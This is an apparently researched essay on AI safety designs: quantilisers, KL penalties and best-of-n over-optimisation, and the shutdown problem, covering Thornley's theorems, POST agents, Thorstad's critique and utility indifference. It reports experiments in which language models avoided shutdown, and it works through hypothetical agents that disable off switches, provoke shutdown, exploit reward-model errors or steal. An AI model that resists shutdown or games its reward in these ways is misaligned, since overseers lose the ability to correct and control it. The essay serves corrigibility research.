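The higher target after a successful bus journey makes up for the times when the bus fails, since two thirds of 5.25 is 3.5. When a target falls outside an option's range, the robot can mix options. For a target of 2.5, it could walk to the market and buy three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. The post proves that this method meets every achievable target on average, provided the agent's model of the world is right.

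Meeting a target on average is not enough for safety. An agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could do so on average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's method therefore favours intermediate actions and uses the remaining freedom of choice to apply separate safety criteria. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several quantities at once, such as the number of apples and their price. Their safety criteria include avoiding states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable and staying close to a default policy. They advise against fully optimising even these criteria.

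No ordinary maximiser has the robot's goal of an average of 3.5 apples. As with the goal of a 50% chance of full shelves, expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so it cannot peak only at that average. A maximiser could instead minimise the distance between the number of apples and a target, but it would then take any available step to make a miss less likely.

However, most of the safety in this design comes from the added criteria, which a maximiser could have as penalties. There is also little evidence about how such agents behave in practice. Dima and colleagues' numerical experiments measured how quickly part of the method runs on small random environments. The project also requires a hard-coded decision rule, and *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* says this excludes systems in which a single large neural network chooses the actions.

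### Quantilisers

Dima and colleagues suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is true only if harmful actions are rare among those the agent draws from. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, designed quantilisers with this in mind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser needs a baseline probability for each option, which might reflect how likely a human would be to choose that option.

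The agent sorts the options by expected utility and goes down the list until their baseline probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then draws one of these options at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. If the last option would take the total above q, only part of its probability counts. Here is a quantiliser with q = 10%, using the chance of full shelves as the score:

| Plan | Baseline probability | Score | Quantiliser's probability |
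| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disable the off switch | 0.001% | 95 | 0.01% |
| Arrange a backup shipment | 4.999% | 93 | 49.99% |
| Place a larger order | 25% | 90 | 50% |
| Place the usual order | 70% | 80 | 0% |

Disabling the switch and arranging a backup shipment together account for 5% of the baseline. Larger orders supply the other 5% needed to reach 10%, and dividing each share by 10% gives the last column.

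The expected harm from a quantiliser is at most 1/q times the expected harm from its baseline. To prove this, let γ(a) be the baseline probability of option a and P(a) the quantiliser's. The quantiliser divides γ(a), or part of it, by q, or else gives the option no probability at all, so P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every option. Now let c(a) be the harm from option a, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

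Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

If the baseline has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's risk is therefore at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds even if no one knows which options are harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

A smaller q raises the score but also allows more harm. Suppose that disabling the switch does hidden harm worth 50,000 points:

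| Agent | Average score | Expected hidden harm | Score minus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 83.2 | 0.5 | 82.7 |
| Quantiliser, q = 10% | 91.5 | 5 | 86.5 |
| Quantiliser, q = 1% | 93.0 | 50 | 43.0 |
| Maximiser | 95 | 50,000 | −49,905 |

In this example, the 10% quantiliser does better than the baseline and the 1% quantiliser does much worse. Choosing q well requires some idea of how much harm the baseline does. *When to use quantilization* justifies such an estimate by arguing that people who write a reward function may forget some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If nothing more is known about the missing harms, quantilising gives the best guaranteed result.

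### Where the bound stops helping

Taylor found that quantilisers do poorly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a system quantilises with q = 10% on each of 30 days. Each day's choice is at most 10 times as likely as under the baseline, but a particular sequence of 30 choices could be up to 10³⁰ times as likely. If the harms add up from day to day, the total stays within 10 times the baseline's. But if the harm comes from a combination of choices, such as small purchases that together corner the market, the daily bound gives almost no protection. Quantilising over plans for the whole month restores the bound, but then the system can't be nearly as selective.

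MIRI also reports a problem with baselines whose ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects. These effects may cancel out on average, so the baseline looks harmless, but a quantiliser could multiply the harms by up to 1/q without multiplying the benefits by as much.

A quantiliser's safety depends more on its baseline than on its randomness. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends arguments about power-seeking beyond maximisers to other decision rules, including quantilisers. Suppose the baseline contains ten equally likely plans, nine of which require the system to stay switched on. A 10% quantiliser takes the best plan, so if we pick its utility function at random, it stays on nine times in ten. The bound still holds, but it is useless here because a plan drawn from the baseline also keeps the system on nine times in ten.

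### Is a quantiliser a maximiser?

A quantiliser gets the highest expected utility of any policy that gives no option more than 1/q times its baseline probability. It gives the best option as much probability as this limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A policy that exceeds the limit for any option cannot guarantee the bound on harm, because that option might be the only harmful one.

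A quantiliser therefore maximises expected utility over a restricted set of policies. However, a utility function on outcomes cannot express this restriction, because it applies to probabilities. The 10% quantiliser divides its choices almost equally between plans that score 93 and 90. An ordinary maximiser would do this only if the two plans had equal expected utility, and then choosing the same one every time would be just as good.

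Whether this counts as maximising depends on the definition. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* forbids its agents to maximise any function of the world's state or history, but lets them optimise functions of their own policy, such as its randomness. By that standard, a quantiliser is not the dangerous kind of maximiser. But the dispute is about whether an ordinary maximiser could be equally safe.

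When there are only a few options, a maximiser can meet the same bound on harm. The designer assigns a utility of minus infinity to every option whose baseline probability is below q, and the agent maximises as usual. With q = 10%, this agent places the larger order. It always takes an option for which γ(a) is at least q, so γ(a)/q is at least 1 and the bound holds. The utility function is short, and the designer can write it without knowing which options are harmful, so it is the kind of specific answer that critics must give under premise (3).

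This maximiser fails when there are very many options. A language model can answer a question in so many ways that hardly any answer has a baseline probability as high as 1%, so the rule would forbid almost all of them. A quantiliser can still spread its choice over many answers. A critic could reply that the designer should offer the maximiser only policies within the limit, and it would then pick the quantiliser's policy. This reply seems right to me, but it also means that the safety comes from the limit on policies, whatever we call the agent.

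### Penalties for leaving the baseline

Developers of language models more often use a penalty than a limit. They train a base model further to score highly with a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model's behaviour. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖γ) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/γ(a)).

The agent picks the probabilities p that maximise Σ p(a)U(a) − λD(p‖γ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find them, let p*(a) = γ(a)·exp(U(a)/λ)/Z, where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the expression turns it into

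λ log Z − λD(p‖p*).

Z does not depend on p. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore p*, so p(a) ∝ γ(a)·exp(U(a)/λ).

Like a quantiliser, this agent maximises something that depends on its own probabilities as well as on outcomes. But the formula puts no cap on how far it can raise an option's probability. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of p(a)/γ(a) − 1. Probabilities then rise in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. Suppose a software fault raises the score for disabling the off switch from 95 to 120:

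| Rule | Chance of disabling the switch at 95 | Chance at 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100% |
| KL penalty, strength 2 | 0.025% | 99% |
| Chi-squared penalty, strength 0.5 | 0.012% | 0.06% |
| Quantiliser, q = 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is close to zero. This happens when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance that a baseline output scores above t is 1/t³. An agent can raise its average score by about 15 points, at a divergence of about 0.15, by producing outputs that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases. It can achieve the same gain at a divergence of only about 0.0003 by producing outputs that score above a million in 0.001% of cases.

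If those extreme scores are errors, the agent earns a high score but is no more useful than the base model. It also produces the million-point outputs ten trillion times as often as the baseline does, whereas a quantiliser with q = 1% could produce them at most 100 times as often. Heavy tails still limit quantilising. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that draws at random from the baseline outputs above a threshold, which amounts to quantilising. If the errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails than true quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back down to the baseline's.

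To see whether real scores are heavy-tailed, they tested two open reward models on 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most results suggested light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best of these texts 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 for a gain of a few hundredths of a point.

Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either, because the errors may depend on an answer's quality. If only mediocre answers ever receive badly wrong scores, an extremely high score most likely belongs to a mediocre answer. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why too much optimisation made language models worse in earlier experiments.

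### Over-optimisation in language models

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design, but a common method called best-of-n comes close to it. The system samples n answers from a base model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Because an answer must be among the n samples to be returned, no answer becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model. Expected harm is therefore at most n times the base model's, the same bound as for a quantiliser with q = 1/n. The methods differ, since with n = 100 the returned answer comes from the top 1% only about 63% of the time.

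Best-of-n is also argmax over a small random set of options. This supports the critics' case against premise (4), because a maximiser that chooses from only n samples of a trusted baseline obeys the same kind of bound as a quantiliser.

The bound does not prevent over-optimisation. Suppose an answer is good if its score is above the median but below the top 1%, where errors dominate. A single sample is good 49% of the time. Best-of-6 returns a good answer 93% of the time, but best-of-100 does so only 37% of the time and best-of-500 less than 1%. A quantiliser with q = 1% would never return a good answer.

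Khalaf and colleagues argue that this pattern is typical. Their theorem says that as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold for all of them. If the good answers were those between the 10th and 50th percentiles and between the 90th and 99th, the share of good answers would fall from 49% at n = 1 to 37% at n = 3, rise to 71% at n = 25, and fall back to 37% at n = 100. Their method for choosing n relies on a single turning point, so it could choose the wrong n in such a case.

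Best-of-n sampling can imitate a KL penalty. Sampling directly from the penalised policy is impractical for a language model because it requires summing over every possible continuation of a text. Best-of-n comes very close to the same policy if the system chooses the value of n at random, as one plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution.

Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other part grows like ε√n, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers. If ε is 0.01, this second part is about 0.1 with 100 samples and 1 with 10,000, up to a constant factor. They also prove that losses of roughly this size occur in some cases.

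They then tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with several base models. The accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. With the chi-squared penalty, accuracy did not fall in this way, because the strength of the penalty, not the number of samples, determined how far the system could move from the base model.

Even perfect selection gains little from very large n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. The best of n answers is then, on average, at most √(2 log n) standard deviations better than a typical one. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 raises that limit from about 3.0 to 4.3, while the bound on harm rises from 100 to 10,000 times the baseline's.

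## Incomplete preferences and accepting shutdown

Milder optimisation does not reliably stop the warehouse system from disabling its off switch. The most developed proposal for an agent that leaves the switch alone drops completeness, the axiom that rules out preferential gaps. The proposal starts from theorems showing that agents with complete preferences nearly always care about when they shut down.

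### The knife edge

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down when its programmers press a button. They also wanted the agent to neither prevent nor cause the button press, to ensure that any new agents it builds also obey the button, and to otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will make sacrifices to keep the button from being pressed if this payoff is too low, and to get it pressed if the payoff is too high. In the second case, it might deliberately do harm to alarm the programmers.

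Suppose the warehouse system's normal work is worth 100 points and there is a 50% chance that the operator will press the button. The system can give up 1 point to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows its expected utility.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hinder the press | Provoke the press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 95 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
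| 110 | 105 | 100.1 | 108.9 |

The system leaves the button alone only if the payoff is between 97.75 and 100.25. If interfering loses the system 0.01 points instead, this range is only 0.025 points wide. A designer can put the payoff in this range by setting it equal to the value of normal work, which is the idea behind the indifference methods in the next section.

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three more general theorems that do not assume the agent has a utility function. The first assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, likes better chances of getting what it prefers, and does not mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will always try to prevent the press if it prefers what will happen when the button stays unpressed, and will always try to cause one if it prefers what will happen after a press.

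The second theorem shows how often an agent with complete and transitive preferences will have a preference of this kind. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and, between two histories of the same length, always prefers the one with more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short history with 3 facts and a long one with 4. It must then prefer a long history with 5 facts to that short one, and the short one to a long history with 3. So for each short history, there is at most one long history to which the agent is indifferent. If each history can contain 0 to 5 facts, the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long history. If each can contain 0 to 99 facts, it can be indifferent in at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs.

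The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent prefers finding 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow to finding 5 on each day, and prefers 5 on each day to 6 today and 3 tomorrow. If it also prefers 5 on each day to 5 today followed by shutdown, then by transitivity it prefers 4 then 7 to 5 then shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. If it prefers the shutdown option instead, it also prefers 5 then shutdown to 6 then 3, so it would give up a fact today to cause shutdown tomorrow. If it is indifferent, it would make both sacrifices. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to cause or prevent shutdown.

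An agent that meets all the conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button, so a safe agent must violate at least one of them. Thornley found no condition that developers could obviously remove while keeping the agent useful, but went on to explore removing completeness.

### Preferences only within a length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a whole history of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. POST has two parts:

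- The agent has a preference between many pairs of histories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two histories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to choose lengths at random by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length.

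Suppose a POST agent wants paperclips. It prefers a long history with 3 paperclips to a long one with 2, but chooses at random between either of these and a short history with 1. As with the gap between the two job offers, no single utility function can represent these preferences, so POST satisfies premise (1) even when utility may depend on everything that happens. A large enough pay rise would settle the choice between the jobs, but even a million extra paperclips would not make a POST agent prefer the long history.

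An agent that decided at random whether to resist shutdown would not be safe. Thornley's reply is that real agents are uncertain about when shutdown will come, so they choose between lotteries over lengths. The proposal therefore needs a rule for lotteries, and Thornley derives one from POST and three further conditions:

- Negative Dominance: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some possible history of the first to some possible history of the second.
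- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never go round in a circle.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if the agent has any preference between lotteries that share some but not all of their possible lengths, it also has one in the clearest cases. In these, one lottery gives a better history in nearly every state of the world and a worse one in none.

If two lotteries have no lengths in common, POST rules out any preference between their histories, so Negative Dominance rules out any preference between the lotteries. The other two conditions rule out preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths. To see why, suppose an agent wants to earn money, three states of the world are equally likely, and a case is clear enough when one option does better in two of them.

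| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A earns more than B in two states, and in the third state their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference between them in that state. Non-Arbitrariness therefore implies that the agent prefers A to B. It likewise prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, which violates Acyclicity. A longer table produces the same kind of cycle if "nearly every state" means more than two in three.

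The agent therefore has preferences only between same-length lotteries, which give a positive probability to exactly the same lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent's options are always same-length lotteries. Disabling the switch might lower the chance of shutdown tomorrow from 99% to 1%, but not to zero. An agent that put the chance at exactly zero could not revise it in response to any evidence, and would bet everything it had against shutdown for no gain.

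### Refusing to pay for a shift

The next step is a principle that Thornley calls "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Suppose an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to decide which free flavour you get, and you have no preference between the flavours. For a dollar, the server will make one flavour more likely. According to the principle, you would always decline.

More exactly, suppose one lottery gives outcomes X₁, X₂ and so on with some probabilities, and the agent has no preference between any of these outcomes. A second lottery gives Y₁, Y₂ and so on with different probabilities, none of them 0 or 1. If each Y is as good as or worse than the corresponding X, and at least one is worse, the agent prefers the first lottery.

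Let X₁ be what an option leads to if shutdown comes after one step, X₂ what it leads to if shutdown comes after two, and so on. The agent has no preference between these, because their lengths differ. The principle then implies what Thornley calls Neutrality, under which the agent always chooses one same-length lottery over another if it is at least as good given every length and better given some length. The agent therefore never accepts a worse outcome merely to make one length more likely than another.

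Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants only paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip but makes a longer history much more likely.

| | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

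An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting gives 1.8 on average and allowing it gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options within each column. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in each column, so the agent allows it, even though its only goal is paperclips.

To cover choices among more than two options, Thornley adds the requirement that the agent never takes an option if it prefers another available one. A neutral agent then never resists shutdown if, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good given every length and better given some length. Similar reasoning shows that the agent won't seek shutdown. Thornley thinks resistance almost always meets this condition, since it uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. If this is right, POST agents also satisfy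 premise (2).

### Does the principle hold?

The principle follows from ordinary expected-utility theory when the agent is indifferent between the things whose probabilities shift. Thornley also applies it to preferential gaps, where it has to be assumed separately.

An agent can satisfy POST without the principle. Suppose no history contains more than nine paperclips, and an agent gives every history two scores. Both count the paperclips, but the first adds 10 if the history is long and the second adds 10 if it is short. The agent prefers an option only if both scores have a higher expected value. It never has a preference between a short history and a long one, because the two scores rank them in opposite orders. In the paperclip case, allowing shutdown scores 2.2 and 10.2, while resisting scores 10.8 and 2.8. The agent has no preference, so it chooses at random and sometimes resists. This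 agent satisfies the independence axiom, so the safety of Thornley's agents comes from the principle as well as from POST.

The principle also has an odd consequence for the person with two job offers. If they were certain to get whichever job they chose, they might take the research job even if it paid £100 less. But suppose they had a 99% chance of the teaching job and a 1% chance of the research job, and could swap the two probabilities by giving up £100 of salary in either job. The principle forbids that swap. For the same reason, the guarantee would not cover an AI system that rounded a tiny chance of shutdown to zero, and such a system might resist shutdown at random.

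Thornley argues that if an agent picks at random between two cups of coffee, its user probably doesn't care which one it brings, so training would discourage the agent from bribing the barista to make one cup more likely. This argument is weaker when the agent chooses between histories of different lengths, because developers train it to choose at random between them even though users may care how long it runs. Researchers would therefore have to test whether trained agents follow the principle.

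### Neutrality+

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent managing a user's money has a 1% chance of being shut down after the first step. It can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late, so Neutrality does not favour either.

Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, settles such cases. Let u(X|l) be the expected utility of option X given that the history has length l. An ordinary maximiser ranks options by

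Σ P(l|X)·u(X|l),

where P(l|X) is the probability of length l if the agent chooses X. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ranks them by

Σ w(l)·u(X|l),

where the weights w(l) are the same for every option. With equal weights of 1, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. In the paperclip case, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

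Developers could set the weights by training the agent to be indifferent between particular lotteries. For example, one lottery might give equal chances of a short history with $1 and a long history with nothing, and the other equal chances of a short history with nothing and a long history with $1. If the agent is indifferent between them, it gives a dollar the same weight in short and long histories. Developers could choose other lotteries to make the weights match a realistic estimate of when shutdown will come.

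Thornley derives Neutrality+ by assuming that preferences between histories of the same length satisfy the usual four axioms. He also assumes transitivity and a weak form of independence. Suppose one option has a higher total than another but does worse at some length. We can move some of its utility from lengths where it does better to lengths where it does worse, and the agent is indifferent to each move. After enough moves, the adjusted option does better than the other at every length, so Neutrality applies.

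An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can compare any two same-length lotteries, so its preferences are complete over all the choices that Thornley expects it to face in use. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, when developers have it choose between histories of different lengths.

### Beyond maximisers, or only beyond well-informed ones?

The two formulas differ only in that w(l) replaces P(l|X). A maximiser that believed each length had a fixed probability w(l), whatever it did, would rank options the same way, provided its other beliefs were accurate. Thornley agrees that the agent acts like a maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it shuts down. This supports the critics' case against premise (4), because a maximiser whose information is limited in this way behaves the same.

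Thornley replies that a POST agent can know that it could delay its shutdown. A developer who relied on a false belief would have to instil it, hope that the agent never discovered the truth, and keep the false belief from distorting the agent's other beliefs. For example, an agent that was certain shutdown was impossible might revise its beliefs about physics to fit. These are good practical reasons to prefer POST, but they do not show that only a non-maximiser can behave this way.

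No maximiser with accurate beliefs and a fixed utility function on histories makes all the same choices. A variation on one of Thornley's cases shows why. An agent has earned $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. After heads, it will earn nothing more and run to the end. After tails, it will earn $3 more if it keeps running, but there is an 80% chance of shutdown first. For 10 cents, it can lower that chance to 20%. Once tails has come up, a neutral agent won't pay. Before the toss, with equal weights, it compares these plans:

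| Plan | Early shutdown | Runs on after heads | Runs on after tails | Average if it runs on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | $2.00 (40%) | $2.00 (50%) | $5.00 (10%) | $2.50 |
| Resist after tails | $1.90 (10%) | $2.00 (50%) | $4.90 (40%) | $3.29 |

The plan to resist scores 1.90 + 3.29 = 5.19, and the plan to allow shutdown scores 4.50. The agent therefore prefers the plan to resist, although it would reject resistance after seeing tails. Both plans lead to the same result after heads, so these preferences violate independence, which an expected-utility maximiser's preferences never do.

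The reversal satisfies premise (3) only if "the same behaviour" means the same choice in every task. It is also a flaw, because it gives the agent a reason to build a robot in advance that will resist on its behalf. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". Thornley replies that such commitments usually use up resources, and that an agent indifferent to early shutdown would choose the method that uses the fewest. People would probably notice that method in time to switch the agent off, he argues.

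To rebut the claim that maximisers cannot accept shutdown, critics need only one maximiser that leaves the off switch alone. The theorems show that a maximiser with accurate beliefs will seldom leave it alone if it cares only about results such as paperclips and the time of shutdown. But its utility function could also penalise resisting shutdown. Thornley doubts that developers could train a sufficiently general aversion to resistance, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, delaying shutdown by manipulating a user is resistance, but delaying it by satisfying the user is not. POST avoids this difficulty because it refers only to the length of a history. Its specific advantage over maximising is therefore that an agent can be neutral about shutdown while having accurate beliefs and no concept of resistance.

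### Where neutral agents can still go wrong

Neutrality does not prevent an agent from resisting shutdown when it gives up nothing by resisting. Thornley imagines an agent that makes paperclips and builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Moving the factory would mean fewer paperclips, so a neutral agent leaves it there. Several independent ways to shut the agent down would make this kind of accident much less likely.

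The case is harder when survival gives the agent information. Suppose the paperclip agent would take surviving after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and would then expect 10 paperclips in a long history instead of 2. Resisting is now worse than allowing shutdown given a short history, but better given a long one. With equal weights, resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown still scores 4, so the agent resists.

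Thornley answers that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent then expected 11 paperclips, it would prefer this minimal resistance, which in Thornley's example lowers the chance of early shutdown only from 90% to 89.99%. Thornley also expects agents to learn more from surviving without resisting, since this would suggest that people will let them continue. These are plausible predictions about what future agents will believe, but the theorems do not guarantee them.

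Neutral agents can also be careless about provoking shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn money for its user by working or by stealing:

| | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | $1 (1%) | $101 (99%) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (99%) | $102 (1%) | $3 |

Stealing earns a dollar more in both columns, so the neutral agent steals, whereas an agent that maximised the average would choose to work. Thornley points out that people could shut the neutral agent down, retrain it to care about the law, and repeat this after each new failure. This helps only if the harm done before shutdown is tolerable.

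An agent that is careless about being shut down need not be careless about every accident. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that being hit by a car does not count. A robot can then accept a delay to cross the road safely. However, cutting the power without sending the signal would not count as shutdown either, and the agent might give something up to prevent it. Developers would have to ensure that the definition covered every shutdown method they might need in an emergency.

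### The 2026 reassessment

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, concludes that the theorems need substantial further assumptions to support the claim that AI poses an existential risk. Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad compares this with a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. An emphatic request to shut down would give an AI system evidence that continuing might be disastrous. If the system cared about people's wishes, it would also distinguish between tampering with the button before and after the request, which would violate the theorem's condition that the agent does not mind tampering as such.

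This does not refute the theorem, but it shows that anyone using it must still argue that a powerful agent might ignore such a warning or not care about it. Thornley designed POST for agents whose training has failed to make them care about the right things. Thorstad answers that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an urgent warning.

Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations unlike their training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Many of these functions give less reward for shutdown than for some state the agent can keep returning to, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that real systems generalise from what they have learned, so a model that would not steal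 a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers then found that explaining to three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour. The tests do not show how a more capable agent would act if it had a strong reason to stay on.

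Thorstad also argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In one example, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, or for five if it moves onto a button that delays shutdown. A POST agent chooses between these lengths at random, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the longer one. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

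Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car because paying is a waste whether or not someone smashes the windscreen. The driver's reasoning fails because the driver would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. A POST agent has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. The user may have one, however, and in the theft example the agent's indifference costs the user an average of $97. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the agent would be to resist shutdown without POST, which Thorstad thinks the theorems leave open.

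## Utility functions designed to accept shutdown

To refute premise (3), a critic has to produce a utility function whose maximiser leaves the off switch alone. Researchers have been trying to write one since at least 2010. According to *Utility indifference*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, the system should neither prevent nor cause a press of the switch, and it should want to keep the switch working even if it can rewrite its own code.

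### Histories and end states

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that preferences over whole histories, and not only over end states, can allow a system to accept shutdown. For example, a system can prefer that people stay in control throughout the month and still plan effectively to have full shelves at the end of it. Thorstad's distinction between tampering with the button before and after a shutdown request relies on a preference over histories.

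A designer who has this freedom still has to work out which function to write. Suppose the system gets 100 points for full shelves and loses 1,000 if it carries on after the operator has asked it to stop. It now has a reason to keep the operator from asking, perhaps by hiding its mistakes. The designer could penalise hiding mistakes too, but Soares and colleagues object that each new penalty gives the system a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They think a system that searches for such methods is dangerous even if it is bound to find none.

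A utility function over end states can also make a system accept shutdown if it ranks shutdown above every other outcome. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defend this idea in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024). Such a system would switch itself off as soon as it could, so an escape from human control would end in shutdown. It might also manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not very serious, but the design still fails the requirement that the system accept shutdown without seeking it.

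### Compensation for being switched off

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined guarding an AI of unknown motives with explosives and a person holding the detonator. A clever AI that meant to misbehave would take control of the detonator first. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan, and it would probably not bother.

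Armstrong's method creates this indifference without requiring anyone to understand the AI's utility function. From the utility of each world in which the explosion happens, the method subtracts the average utility of such worlds, then adds the average utility of worlds in which the explosion doesn't happen. Both averages cover only worlds that were the same up to that point.

Soares and colleagues adapted this to the shutdown button. The system takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that reveals whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes an action a₂. Let U_N be the utility function for its normal work and U_S one that rewards shutting down safely. The combined function is

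U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where the correction term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

Each E is the expected utility after a₁, given that nobody presses the button or that somebody does.

In the last section's example, normal work was worth 100 points, there was a 50% chance of a press, and the system could give up 1 point to change that chance. Suppose U_S is 5 if the system stops after a press and 0 if it carries on.

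| First action | Utility if not pressed | f | Utility if pressed | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 100 | 95 | 5 + 95 = 100 | 100 |
| Hinder the press | 99 | 94 | 5 + 94 = 99 | 99 |
| Provoke the press | 99 | 94 | 5 + 94 = 99 | 99 |

The system leaves the button alone, and would still do so if interfering lowered its score by only a millionth of a point. If somebody then presses the button, stopping scores 5 + 95 and carrying on scores 0 + 95, so the system stops. A fixed payoff for shutdown had to fall within a narrow range, but f adjusts to the value of the work.

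This is a specific function that a designer can write down without first working out what a safe system would do, and the system can recalculate it for each new task. It therefore meets the conditions for an informative answer to premise (3). Unusually for a utility function, though, its correction term depends on the system's own expectations, so the utility of a given history changes when the system's beliefs change.

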